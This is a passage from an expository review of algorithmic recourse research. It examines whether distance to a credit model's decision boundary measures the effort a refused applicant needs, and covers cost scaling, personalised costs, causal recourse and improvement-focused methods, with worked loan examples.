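Ustun and colleagues also used their programme to test how ordinary modelling choices affect recourse. They measured cost in percentiles, which makes changes in different features comparable. A person's percentile on a feature is the share of the population with the same value or a lower one. If an income of 30 is at the 40th percentile and an income of 40 is at the 65th, raising income from 30 to 40 is a shift of 25 percentiles, or 0.25. When several features change, the cost is the largest single shift. A cost of 0.25 means that every way of getting accepted involves moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Like the L-infinity norm, this measure doesn't depend on how many other features have to move.

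The first experiment varied the L1 penalty, a common training setting that penalises the total size of a model's weights. It pushes some weights to exactly zero, which leaves a simpler model. (This is the L1 norm again, but applied to the weights instead of a person's changes.) Ustun and colleagues trained nine logistic regressions on the credit-card data, with penalties from 1 to 1,000. They treated spending, payments and education as changeable, with education only able to go up, and solved the programme for every person each model rejected.

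The penalty had little effect on test error but a large effect on recourse. With a small penalty, everyone had recourse. As the penalty grew, the models dropped features that people could have acted on, and some people lost recourse as a result. The median cost nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39. Ustun and colleagues make clear in their workshop paper that this median covers only people who still had recourse. Because it excludes those with an infinite cost, it understates how much harder it became for refused applicants as a whole to reverse the decision.

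Ustun and colleagues repeated the audit with different action sets and traced the missing recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. A lender could replace it with one recording whether the person had defaulted *recently*. They point out that a lender who compared these models only on error could easily pick one that leaves some people without recourse, even though another is almost as accurate and gives everyone recourse. They do not claim that stronger penalties always reduce recourse.

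In the second experiment, Ustun and colleagues tested the effect of leaving young adults out of the training data. Young adults often have too little credit history to get loans, so lenders have few past cases to learn from. The dataset covered 150,000 borrowers, with ten features and a record of who got into financial distress within two years. The researchers trained a baseline logistic regression on 112,500 of them, and a second model on the same group minus the 14,380 who were under 35. They treated every feature except age and number of dependants as changeable, and set each model's threshold so that it approved 10% of people.

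The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the baseline model and 0.66 under the model trained without them. Under the second model, half of them would have had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles, for example from the 20th to the 86th. The differences were smaller for other age groups. Both models had the same approval rate, action set and cost function, so the increase came from the missing training cases. This compares only two models on one dataset, so the size of the effect might be quite different elsewhere.

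The costs of 0.14 and 0.66 may both be too low, because the action set allows at least one change that no sensible lender would recommend. The baseline model's flipset for a typical 28-year-old includes going from no payments that were 60 to 89 days late to one. In that model, such a late payment adds 0.85 to the score, while one that is 30 to 59 days late subtracts 0.51. The positive sign may arise because counts of late payments tend to rise together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. Since the action set allowed the change, the programme was right to return it as a low-cost way across the boundary. Removing changes like this from the action set could only raise the cost of recourse or leave it the same.

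### What a flat boundary makes easy

If distance can measure effort for any model, it is most likely to do so for a linear one, because the distance to the boundary can be calculated exactly. Under a given norm, the best direction is also the same for everyone who can change the same features, until a feature reaches its limit. A lender could therefore give its refused applicants the same general advice, such as to pay off debt before seeking a raise, and only the amounts would differ.

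Equal steps in that direction also bring equal gains. An applicant who plans to earn 2 more and pay off 4 of debt, but manages only half of each, has made up half of the shortfall. They can finish the plan later or make up the remaining 0.25 by paying off another 2.5 of debt. If they go further than planned, they stay accepted.

According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), people who receive a counterfactual may implicitly assume a simple boundary when they predict what will happen if they act. These predictions can be wrong when a bank's model has a complex boundary. For example, an applicant who does a little more than the advice required could be refused again.

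## Whether distance measures effort

When the boundary is straight, a lender can calculate a refused applicant's distance from it exactly. Treating that distance as a measure of the applicant's effort takes a separate argument, with at least six premises:

1. Each change in a feature is something the person can do.
2. Changes in different features fit on one scale.
3. The scale is the same for everyone and from every starting point.
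4. A person can change one feature without disturbing the others.
5. It is possible to find the nearest accepted point, and a real person could be there.
6. The boundary stays where it is until the person comes back.

If all six premises are true, the person closer to the decision boundary needs less effort to reverse the decision. Premises 1 to 3 are about how to measure a change, and they can fail even for a linear model with two features. Premises 4 to 6, discussed later, are about linked features, curved boundaries and models that change.

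### Features and actions

One way for the loan applicant to get accepted is to earn 10 more, but they would have to do something to raise their income. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who wants a higher income could ask for a raise, look for a better-paid job or work more hours. The distance is 10 in every case, but the effort might be one awkward conversation with a manager or a year of evening shifts.

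One possible defense of distance is that people will choose the easiest action open to them, so distance only has to match the effort of that action. This works if the easiest action is about equally hard for everyone who needs the same change. A lender can't tell whether it is, because a recorded income of 30 doesn't show whether the person's employer ever gives raises.

Distance also doesn't account for time. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in their job for another six months. If the raise would take six gruelling months to win, the person might as well wait. Someone at the same distances who needs the money now, and could move to a better-paid job right away, may do better to go for the income.

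Changing a feature can also affect other parts of a person's life. Someone planning to change jobs for better health insurance would give up a lot by staying in their current job to increase their "length of employment". A raise is worth having whether or not the loan comes through, so an applicant might sensibly prefer it to a change that covers less distance but matters only to the lender.

The decision may also involve more than a yes or no. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, and Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who would accept only a low rate. If the nearest accepted point corresponds to a high-rate loan, the distance to it measures the effort of getting a loan this borrower doesn't want. Getting a low rate might require quite different changes.

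Premise 1 may still be defensible. Ustun and colleagues' integer programme accepts any cost for any permitted change, so a lender could list real actions and give each its own cost. People also seem able to judge what they could act on. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a questionnaire for rating how actionable recourse information is, and the ratings agreed with the choices of separate participants who compared the same kinds of information in pairs. This suggests that the judgements are consistent, though people can agree that an action looks feasible and still be wrong.

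### Dollars, grades and percentiles

Premise 2 runs into trouble as soon as the lender changes its units. Suppose it records debt in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands. The applicant's debt is now 100 instead of 10, and its weight is −0.01 instead of −0.10. Every applicant's score and decision stay the same. But the nearest point under L2 moves, because the length of the weights is different:

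t = 0.5 / (0.05² + 0.01²) = 0.5 / 0.0026 = 192.3

The change is 192.3 × (0.05, −0.01), which means earning $9,615 more and paying off $192. The old advice was to earn $2,000 more and pay off $4,000. The L1 advice switches from paying off $5,000 to earning $10,000 more, because income now has the larger weight.

Changing the units can also reverse which of two people is closer to the boundary. Suppose two applicants both have an income of 30 and a debt of 10. The first can change only income and needs 10 more, while the second can change only debt and has to pay off 5. With debt in thousands, their distances are 10 and 5, so the second applicant needs less effort by this measure. If debt is instead measured in hundreds, the distances are 10 and 50, and the first applicant needs less.

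Wachter and colleagues showed the same problem in the law-school data, where grade averages range over a few points and LSAT results over dozens. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an LSAT result of 18.3 and a predicted score below the mean. Under plain L2, with race limited to its two actual values, the nearest counterfactual that reached the mean had a grade average of 8.4 and an LSAT result of 20.6. American grade averages normally stop at around 4. Because plain L2 counts a point of grade average the same as a point on the LSAT, the shortest route to the mean was an impossible improvement in grades.

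Wachter and colleagues then divided each change by how much the feature varies across students. Using the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, they got an average of 2.9 and an LSAT result of 34.1. (The formula they print divides the squared change by the standard deviation. It needs the square of the standard deviation to remove the effect of units completely.) The version they recommend uses L1 and the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To find a feature's MAD, take its median, work out how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances:

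MAD_k = median over all people j of |X_jk − median of feature k|

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Under this distance, the student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the LSAT score changed, to 34.9. Units no longer matter, because recording a feature in hundreds instead of thousands multiplies the change and the MAD by the same factor. A few extreme records also affect the MAD less than they affect the standard deviation.

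Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) makes the advice depend on who else is in the data. Suppose an applicant could reverse a denial by either earning $10,000 more or paying off $5,000 of debt. If the MAD is $12,000 for income and $4,000 for debt, the distances are 10/12 = 0.83 and 5/4 = 1.25, so the advice is to earn more. If another lender's past applicants had more similar incomes, with a MAD of $6,000, the distance for income would be 1.67 and the advice would be to pay off debt, even though the applicant and the model's formula are the same. Barocas and colleagues make this point with two competing lenders, one whose scaling equates an extra year in a job with $5,000 of annual income and another whose scaling equates it with $10,000. If more than half of the people in the data share the same value for a feature, such as no late payments, its MAD is zero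 and the distance can't be calculated because it requires dividing by zero.

A feature that varies a lot between people isn't necessarily easy for one person to change, but using the MAD as a guide to effort assumes that it is. Ages vary widely, and nobody can choose theirs. Incomes vary partly because people started out with different advantages. Wachter and colleagues offer their distance only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task. They have a better reason for it when the task is checking a record for mistakes, because errors in separate entries may well be independent, and L1 corresponds to a standard statistical model of such errors. But the chance that an entry is wrong has little to do with how hard it would be for the person to change.

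Ustun and colleagues use percentiles instead. If Q_j(v) is the percentile of the value v on feature j, written as a fraction, and a_j is the change, their two costs are:

maximum percentile shift = the largest value, over all features j, of |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|

total log-percentile shift = sum over all features j of |log((1 − Q_j(x_j + a_j)) / (1 − Q_j(x_j)))|

The first cost function is used in the two credit experiments. The second is for building flipsets, and it assigns a higher cost to shifts near the top of the distribution. (The printed formula omits the absolute-value bars, which would give every increase a negative cost.) Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile has a cost of 0.11, but moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of 0.69. The paper's example is income, where this seems reasonable. For debt, it means that moving down from the 95th percentile to the 90th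 has a cost of 0.69, while moving down from the 10th to the 5th has a cost of only 0.05.

These rules can give very different results for the same raise. In the table, which uses invented figures, two people each earn 10 more. The first moves from the 40th percentile to the 65th, and the second from the 97th to the 98th.

| Rule | Income from 30 to 40 | Income from 140 to 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
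| Thousands of dollars | 10 | 10 |
| Divided by a MAD of 12 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Maximum percentile shift | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Total log-percentile shift | 0.54 | 0.41 |

The raises are equally hard under the first two rules. The poorer person's raise is 25 times as hard under the third rule and about a third harder under the fourth. Ustun and colleagues also assume by default that a shift of one percentile is equally hard in every feature, but suggest that an expert could set different difficulties.

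Features can therefore always be put on one scale, but there are too many ways to do it. None of these scales is based on observing what a change requires of people. Barocas and colleagues argue that the sensible reference point is the money, effort or time a change requires, which lies outside the data and differs from person to person.

### Whose costs?

*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) lets refused applicants rate how hard each feature would be for them to change. The tool works with generalised additive models, whose score is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features. An applicant sees five plans, rates the features, sets limits if they wish, and asks for five new plans. The tool multiplies the distance for a feature by 0.1 if the applicant rates it "very easy", by 0.5 for "easy", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard",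 and it removes any feature rated "impossible".

If the loan applicant rates debt as "very easy" to change, paying off 5 counts as a distance of 0.5 under L1. If they rate it as "very hard", it counts as 50, and earning 10 more becomes the better choice. The designers chose the multipliers, and nothing shows that a "very hard" change takes a hundred times the effort of a "very easy" one. But the multipliers let two people at the same point get different advice.

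In the user study, 41 crowdworkers who had passed a short quiz imagined being applicants refused by a model that used data from LendingClub, an online lender. They looked for a plan they would be happy with. Eight chose one of the five standard plans, and 33 chose a later plan based on their own preferences. This may be partly because there were more preference-based plans to choose from, since participants typically saw about 15 plans and the last ten reflected their preferences.

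The participants' ratings are stronger evidence against a common scale. Changing the loan amount was rated "very easy" for six of the plans they chose and "impossible" for nine. No single weight for that feature could suit both groups. With an average weight, the system would recommend smaller loans to people who can't use them and steer others away from a change they find very easy.

The participants still cared about the size of the changes. They chose plans that changed about two features on average, and they often praised small changes. One rejected a plan because it would have cut the loan by more than 30%. Another liked reducing their use of available credit because it was "good for me anyway", the kind of outside benefit Barocas and colleagues had in mind. So a smaller change to a feature may well be easier for a given person, even though distances can't be compared between people.

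Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, simulated how much such differences could matter. Their main dataset imitates German credit records and has four features that people can in principle change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They let each simulated person change only some of the four, chosen at random. They then searched for the easiest change that would reverse the decision and leave the person with a record at least as typical as their old one.

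The search succeeded for 95.9% of people when all four features were open to everyone, 79.6% with three, 53.9% with two and 22% with one. Without the requirement for a typical record, more people had recourse, but the pattern was similar. The average L2 cost of the successful changes rose only from 0.057 with four features to 0.077 with one. An auditor who looked at the average alone would see a slight increase in difficulty and miss that most people had lost recourse. Ustun and colleagues' median cost has the same weakness.

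Budde and colleagues also gave each person a random order of preference among the four features. When the search minimised ordinary distance, 61.4% of people got advice that involved one of the features they least wanted to change. When it minimised a cost that rose steeply for less preferred features, the share fell to 38.7%, and just as many people had recourse. The recommended changes were larger in ordinary distance, averaging 0.070 instead of 0.057. Because the preferences were random, the experiment shows what happens if people's costs are unrelated to distance, but not how closely real people's costs follow it.

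### Learning the costs

If the same change takes some people more effort than others, a lender could try to estimate the effort for each person. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) introduces PEAR, an algorithm that makes this estimate from a person's answers to a few questions and then recommends a change. In the paper's experiments, which involved no real users, PEAR found changes that required less effort than those found by methods that use one measure of effort for everyone, and it reversed more decisions.

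Another approach is to ask many people which of two changes would be harder and fit a general cost function to the answers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives every change a positive strength s, so that

probability that a judge finds change A harder than change B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If judges call A harder than B in three comparisons out of four, the Bradley-Terry model gives A three times B's strength. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked the field's cost functions. They proposed four tests of whether a cost function meets the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on Bradley-Terry did best, but only when large language models supplied additional judgements in place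 of human ones.

The strengths reflect how far judges agree that one change is harder than another, not how much harder it is. If 99 out of 100 judges say that paying off $2,000 is harder than paying off $1,000, the ratio of strengths is 99, although the effort may only double. A pool of judges, human or artificial, also produces one set of effort estimates for everybody. These may be better than estimates based on the MAD, but they don't account for how easily a particular person can reduce their loan, or whether they can reduce it at all.

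To learn how hard each change would be for a particular person, and give advice that respects their choices, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans. Collecting all that would itself reduce the person's autonomy, which Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox. *GAM Coach* avoids some of this by running entirely in the applicant's browser, where the preferences can stay, but the model has to be there too. Barocas and colleagues warn that letting people explore the effects of many changes can eventually reveal the whole model, which firms may not accept.

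### What people choose

If distance measured effort, and people preferred less effort, they would favour recommendations with shorter distances. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 participants. Whether participants accepted a recommendation did not correlate with its distance. Their willingness to act on it was highest at the shortest distance and about the same at all longer distances.

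The result on acceptance is the less damaging of the two to distance as a measure of effort, because people may accept a demanding plan that seems fair or reject an easy one because they resent the refusal. Willingness to act should be closer to effort, and the shortest distance did have an advantage there. A distance that picks out the easiest option could still be good enough for giving advice. It would be of little use for deciding whether one person's recourse is twice as hard as another's, or for averaging over a population, because those uses require the longer distances to reflect effort too.

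People's view of a recommendation may also depend on how they feel about the decision. In a separate experiment by Tominaga and colleagues, 534 people took part in a scenario about a car loan. Those who initially rejected the AI's decision found the recommendation less reasonable and less feasible, and they tended to end up with a negative view of the decision. Some changed their minds when they felt that the recommendation explained the lender's criteria or gave them a realistic plan. The researchers didn't assign people's first reactions at random, so something else about these participants may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about using feasibility ratings to measure effort, since the ratings may partly reflect anger about the decision.

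A personal form of distance does better. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) followed 41 participants over two days as they considered realistic credit applications, and proposes a two-stage model of their choices. A person first rules out any recommendation they find unacceptable, then picks the closest of those that remain, using their own weights for the features. This model predicted their preferred recommendations with 84.37% accuracy. The first stage serves as a personal action set and the second replaces the common scale with an individual one, so the result supports distance only if premises 1 and 3 are revised.

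In response to the doubts about distance, *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025) proposes a new function for a search to minimise. The function takes account of both how far a person would have to go and which features are relevant to the criteria for the decision. This fits the car-loan experiment, where people came to accept recommendations that made the criteria clear. However, the new function is further from a measure of effort than distance alone, since a relevant change can be very hard to make.

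All this evidence comes from people in artificial situations. In the most artificial case, *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), three undergraduate research assistants took on the records and preferences of 100 hypothetical people and judged recommendations for them. This can test whether recommendations fit a given set of preferences, but not whether anyone has those preferences. The PEAR paper explains that better tests are rare because researchers would need to create a realistic setting in which a person feels that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own life. None of these studies measured the time, money or hardship involved in making a real change.

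### Effort already made

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, object to measuring effort from a decision boundary. If a lender replaces its model, the boundary moves and every applicant's distance changes, although nobody has worked any more or less. They argue that effort should depend only on a person's history. They also point out that recourse is defined only for people with bad outcomes, so it can't be used to compare the efforts of a refused applicant and an accepted one.

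Their concern is with two people who have identical CVs, one of whom had to work much harder to get there. To measure this, they borrow a philosophical account of effort as force, and from physics the rule that force equals mass times acceleration. The "mass" m stands for disadvantages outside a person's control, such as childhood poverty. The acceleration A comes from the person's record over four years. For income, the formula is

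effort = m × σ(A)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Although they define A through cumulative income, it works out as half the difference between the fourth year's income and the second year's, in units of $10,000.

Two people who each now earn $30,000 and owe $10,000 are the same distance from acceptance under the loan formula. One earned $15,000, $20,000, $25,000 and $30,000 over the four years. The other earned $60,000, $50,000, $40,000 and $30,000. If m is 1 for both, A is 0.5 for the first person and −1 for the second, and their effort scores are 0.62 and 0.27.

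Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people care about such trajectories. They asked 149 Americans with university degrees to compare pairs of households by income, or pairs of defendants by number of arrests. Participants rated how much each pair differed in trend, in four-year total and overall. For households, the overall rating correlated at 0.79 with the difference in trend and 0.65 with the difference in total. For defendants, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.50. The trend was also more strongly linked than the total to the risk scores that participants considered fair.

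This is good evidence that a snapshot leaves out something people find relevant to fairness, but weaker evidence about effort, which participants were not asked to rate. Illness or a factory closure can lower someone's income however hard they work, and a few participants raised possibilities such as retirement or a lost job. The measure of disadvantage is also crude. The dataset had nothing on people's childhoods, so Nguyen and colleagues used race as a stand-in, based on national rates of child poverty. A Black person therefore gets three times the effort score of a white person with the same income history, whatever their childhoods were like. Nguyen and colleagues call the comparison with force a productive metaphor and don't claim it is exact.

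The main reply to their objection is that it concerns the effort someone has already made, not the effort still needed to reverse the decision. Past effort bears on what someone deserves. A refused applicant who wants the loan needs to know how much work is left, and that has to depend on the model. If the lender raises its threshold, the applicant has more to do, even though their past is the same. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that measures of remaining effort are useful in practice. Their own score couldn't replace one, because an applicant can't learn how to get accepted from a score of 0.62 or 0.27.

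But a person's history also affects how hard the next step will be, which the reply doesn't account for. To earn $40,000, the person whose income has been falling needs to get back to what they earned a year ago, perhaps by returning to the same kind of job. The person whose income has been rising needs to earn more than they ever have, though they may be on course to do so in two years. It isn't obvious which of them has the harder task. Their current records are the same, so a distance calculated from those records has to treat the two tasks as equal.

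## When features move together

Premise 4 is that a person can change one feature without changing the others. For the loan applicant, this means debt stays at 10 while income rises from 30 to 40. But people often use some of their extra income to pay off debt.

Suppose each extra $1,000 of income also pays off $300 of debt. The income adds 0.05 to the score and the repayment adds 0.03, so each extra $1,000 raises the score by 0.08. The applicant is 0.5 short, so their income has to rise by $6,250 (0.5 / 0.08 = 6.25), compared with $10,000 if their debt stayed the same. They would then earn $36,250 and owe $8,125, which gives a score of exactly 0.

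Side effects can also make recourse harder. If the applicant responds to a raise by buying a better car on credit, and each extra $1,000 of income brings $300 of new debt, the net gain is only 0.02 per thousand, so the applicant needs a $25,000 raise. At $500 of new debt per thousand, the two effects cancel and no raise is enough.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a similar example. A lender grants a cash loan to anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if their spending rises by a share α of any extra income, they need 0.5 / (1 − α) more. If they spend half of the extra income, they need twice as much as it first seemed, and if they spend all of it, they can never qualify by earning more.

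So the ordinary distance can be too long or too short, depending on what else changes. If the score and the links between features are both linear, the distance formula still works with each feature's total effect on the score in place of its weight. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix to add up these direct and indirect effects. For the applicant who uses part of a raise to pay off debt, the total effects are 0.08 for income and −0.10 for debt. The L2 length of these two numbers is 0.128, so the distance is 0.5 / 0.128 = 3.90 instead of 4.47. The applicant has to earn 2.44 more and pay off 3.05 of debt, in addition to the 0.73 that the raise already pays off.

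### From the nearest point to the cheapest action

The assumption about repayments is a small structural causal model. Such a model has an equation for each feature, which gives its value from the features that cause it and a term for everything the lender hasn't recorded. For debt, the equation might be

debt = 22 − 0.3 × income + u

where u averages zero across the population. Predicting what a raise would do for this applicant takes three steps:

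1. Work out u from the applicant's record. Since 10 = 22 − 9 + u, u is −3. The applicant owes $3,000 less than the average person with the same income.
2. Set income to its new value, 36.25.
3. Recalculate debt with the same u: 22 − 10.875 − 3 = 8.125.

Causality researchers call an action that sets a feature's value an intervention. The interventional question is what would happen on average if people's incomes were set to 36.25. Their average debt would be 11.125, and an applicant with that income and debt would score −0.3 and be refused. The counterfactual question is what would happen to this particular applicant at the same income. This applicant would get the loan. The answers differ because only the counterfactual one accounts for the applicant's unusually low debt.

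A nearest counterfactual in the earlier sense is something else, because finding the closest accepted point involves no causal equations at all. *Algorithmic Recourse* suggests calling such explanations "contrastive" instead. It also proposes changing the problem that a recourse method solves. The usual problem, defined earlier, is to find the cheapest change a such that f(x + a) = +1. The proposed problem is

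minimise cost(a; x) such that f(x_a) = +1

Here x_a is the record the person would have after taking action a, including the action's side effects on other features. The minimum in the second problem is the causal cost of recourse, which some researchers also use to define fair recourse between groups.

Solving the first problem can lead to advice that takes more effort than necessary. Suppose paying off $1,000 takes the applicant one and a half times the effort of earning $1,000. If features change separately, getting the loan by reducing debt takes 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 units of effort and getting it by raising income takes 10, so the advice is to pay off $5,000. If a raise also pays off debt, the income route takes only 6.25 units and becomes the better advice, even though it ends farther from the starting point. Under the same weighting, the distance from (30, 10) to (36.25, 8.125) is 9.06, compared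 with 7.5 for the nearest counterfactual. That distance is larger than the effort because it includes the drop in debt, which follows from the raise without a separate action.

It is debatable whether the repayment is free, since the applicant gives up $1,875 that they could have spent on something else. A causal model predicts the repayment, but someone still has to decide whether to count it as effort.

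Solving the first problem can also produce a recommendation that fails. If an applicant borrows another $300 for every extra $1,000 they earn, following the advice to earn 10 more leaves them owing 13. Their score is then −0.3, and the lender refuses them again. They could avoid this by not borrowing, but the distance doesn't include the effort that takes. *Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there. If the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of height, the prediction may not improve.

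The paper proves that a person who changes only the features named in the advice will, in general, reach the nearest counterfactual only if those features affect no others. It also proves that the action requiring the least effort never takes more effort than an action derived from a nearest counterfactual, provided that action is available and works. The second result follows from the definition of a minimum, so the useful question is how much effort people save.

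The researchers used four features from a German credit dataset: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. They assumed that people could not set the repayment period directly, but that it would change with the loan amount. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort.

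Across 50 refused people, the actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required an average of 39% more effort than the causal method's actions under a logistic regression (standard deviation 24 percentage points), and 65% more under a decision tree (standard deviation 8 points). The researchers fitted the causal equations by linear regression, so these figures show how much effort people would save if those equations were right. The causal method changes which movements count as effort, but it still measures them by L1 distance, with each change divided by the feature's range. This doesn't capture how hard each change is for a particular person.

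Some side effects depend on how a person changes a feature. A new job may raise someone's income and reset their length of employment to zero, while a raise from their current employer would only increase their income. An equation linking income to length of employment can't represent this difference. Side effects may also take time to appear, so *Towards Realistic Models of Change* proposes including time in the cost of recourse.

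### What a lender can promise

A lender can't usually be sure of the equations. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that without the true equations, it is generally impossible to guarantee that an action will work if it affects other features. More data doesn't solve the problem, even from a randomised experiment.

An example adapted from Plečko and colleagues involves a training course that raises test results by an average of 1. Without the course, results follow a symmetrical bell curve centred on 0, and the pass mark is 1. In one possible world, everyone who takes the course gains exactly 1. In another, the course also reverses people's positions, so that someone who would have been half a point above average ends up half a point below it. A person who would get 0.5 without the course would get 1.5 with it in the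 first world and pass, but would still get 0.5 in the second and fail. A randomised trial would give identical results in both worlds, because it compares groups, and results after the course follow the same bell curve in each world.

Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high probability of acceptance instead of a guarantee. They assume that the lender knows the causal graph, meaning which features affect which, and that no unrecorded factor affects two features at once. They offer two methods:

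- The first assumes that unrecorded factors simply add bell-shaped noise to each feature. It considers many equations that could fit the data and averages their predictions for the person.
- The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action doesn't affect.

For the loan applicant, the second method loses a lot of information. The only feature other than income is debt, which income affects, so the comparison group is the whole population. The average person would need an income of 40, so the applicant would hear that they need a raise of 10, although 6.25 would be enough.

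Both methods also require a margin beyond the decision boundary. The average predicted probability of acceptance must exceed 0.5 by a multiple of its standard deviation, so people whose outcomes are less certain get more demanding advice.

Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated loan applications with seven features, where they knew the true equations. With a linear classifier, advice based on a single set of fitted linear equations worked for only 19% of people, and advice based on a single set of fitted curves worked for 41%. The first probabilistic method's advice worked for everyone and required an average effort of 18.0. The main version of the second worked for 94% and required an average effort of 23.7. With the true equations, the average effort would have been 15.8. With a random forest, however, the two simple methods already worked for 94% and 92% of people, so the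 harm from slightly wrong equations varies a great deal between classifiers.

### Different circumstances at the second decision

All the predictions for individuals so far keep u the same. The loan applicant's u = −3 might reflect both thrifty habits, which are likely to last, and a year without car repairs, which may not be repeated. Plečko and colleagues argue that recourse involves two decisions about the same person at different times, and that some of the person's unrecorded circumstances may have changed by the second.

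If all of the applicant's advantage lasts, they need a raise of 6.25. If they can expect to keep half of it, u will average −1.5 and they need a raise of 8.125 to bring their expected score to 0. If none of it lasts, they need a raise of 10. If u varies symmetrically, the last two raises give only an even chance of acceptance, so a cautious applicant would aim higher.

Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam and attends office hours before retaking it. The student scored 0, the pass mark is 1, and attending office hours adds 1 to the score. If nothing else changes, the student passes with exactly 1. But if ability stays the same while sleep and stress take new random values, the probability of passing is one half under the paper's equations.

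The framework divides each unrecorded term into a fixed part and a variable part. It then sets out conditions that it calls post-recourse stability:

- For features that the action doesn't affect, the unrecorded circumstances stay exactly as they were.
- For features that the action does affect, the fixed part stays the same, and the variable part comes from the same distribution as before, given the fixed part.

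The second condition would fail if people did better at a standardised test because they had taken it before. When the conditions hold, people with the same values for a feature's causes have the same distribution of that feature's values before and after recourse. A lender can therefore use its existing records to estimate how much people with an income of 36.25 will owe. It cannot tell from those records whether someone who owed less than others at the first decision will still do so at the second.

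Plečko and colleagues represent that link with a copula, a formula that connects two rankings. Suppose the applicant owes less than 80% of people with the same income do. A parameter τ describes how closely this rank will match their rank at the second decision. If τ is 1, the rank stays the same, as in the three-step calculation above, and if τ is 0, the first rank gives no information about the second. The lender can run the method with several values of τ to see how much the probability of acceptance changes.

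They applied this to credit data from 10,459 people, using a random forest with ten features and an assumed causal graph. For people with many late payments and high balances, they simulated an improvement in both. As τ fell from 1 to 0.7, the predictions for the same person spread out more, so the chance of crossing the boundary depended on τ, which could not be estimated from the data.

With records of the same people before and after they acted on its advice, a lender could estimate τ and might also find that the copula or the stability conditions were wrong. Plečko and colleagues tested this on partly simulated data, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs. Their statistical test behaved correctly when the assumptions held and usually detected a violation in which everyone's rank rose. For such cases they offer another method, which predicts a feature's later value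 from its earlier value and from its causes at both times. It came closer to the true results than a method that ignored the earlier values. But the before-and-after records were all simulated, so it remains unknown how much real borrowers' circumstances carry over.

### Acceptance without improvement

A causal model can also include the outcome the lender is trying to predict, such as whether the applicant will repay. This makes it clear that changing the prediction is different from changing the outcome. Avasarala and colleagues mention people who open dummy credit-card accounts to raise their credit scores. Suppose the lender's model also adds 0.25 for each open account. The applicant could make up the shortfall of 0.5 by opening two cards and never using them. If each card counts as 1, the distance is 2, compared with 5 for paying off debt, but the applicant is no more likely to repay.

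In this case, the distance may be a good measure of the effort needed to get the loan, but not of the effort needed to become a better borrower. A search for the shortest route also tends to favour changes like this, because an indicator of creditworthiness is often easier to change than creditworthiness itself.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, replace the requirement that the model accept the person with a requirement about the outcome:

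minimise cost(a; x) such that the probability of a good outcome after a is at least γ

The person or lender chooses γ, for example 0.95. The method recommends only actions on causes of the outcome, so it never suggests dummy accounts. If the lender's predictions remain accurate after people act, a γ of 0.95 also gives at least a 90% chance of acceptance at a threshold of 0.5.

In one experiment, a model predicted whether programmers had senior-level skills. Experience and education caused skill in the simulation, while activity on the code-sharing site GitHub only reflected it. In a second experiment, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. The table compares causal recourse aimed only at acceptance with the improvement-focused method, using a target probability of 0.95 for both.

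| Simulation and aim | Accepted | Good outcome | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers, acceptance | 100% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Programmers, improvement | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| All features are causes, acceptance | 100% | 49% | 2.44 |
| All features are causes, improvement | 100% | 95% | 4.08 |

The acceptance method recommended that programmers make changes such as adding more code to their GitHub profiles, while the improvement method recommended getting a degree or more experience. The hundredfold difference in effort depends on the effort values that König and colleagues chose, but few people would doubt that getting a degree is harder than adding code to a profile. The lower half of the table shows that preventing gaming isn't enough, because someone who barely reaches a predicted probability of 0.5 still has only about an even chance of a good outcome.

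König and colleagues argue that improvement serves both the lender and the applicants. A lender that promises to accept people after they game the model commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. Without that promise, applicants may work on changes that stop counting once the lender retrains its model. Even other models trained on the same programmer data accepted only 66% of people who had followed the acceptance advice, compared with 98% of those who had followed the improvement advice.

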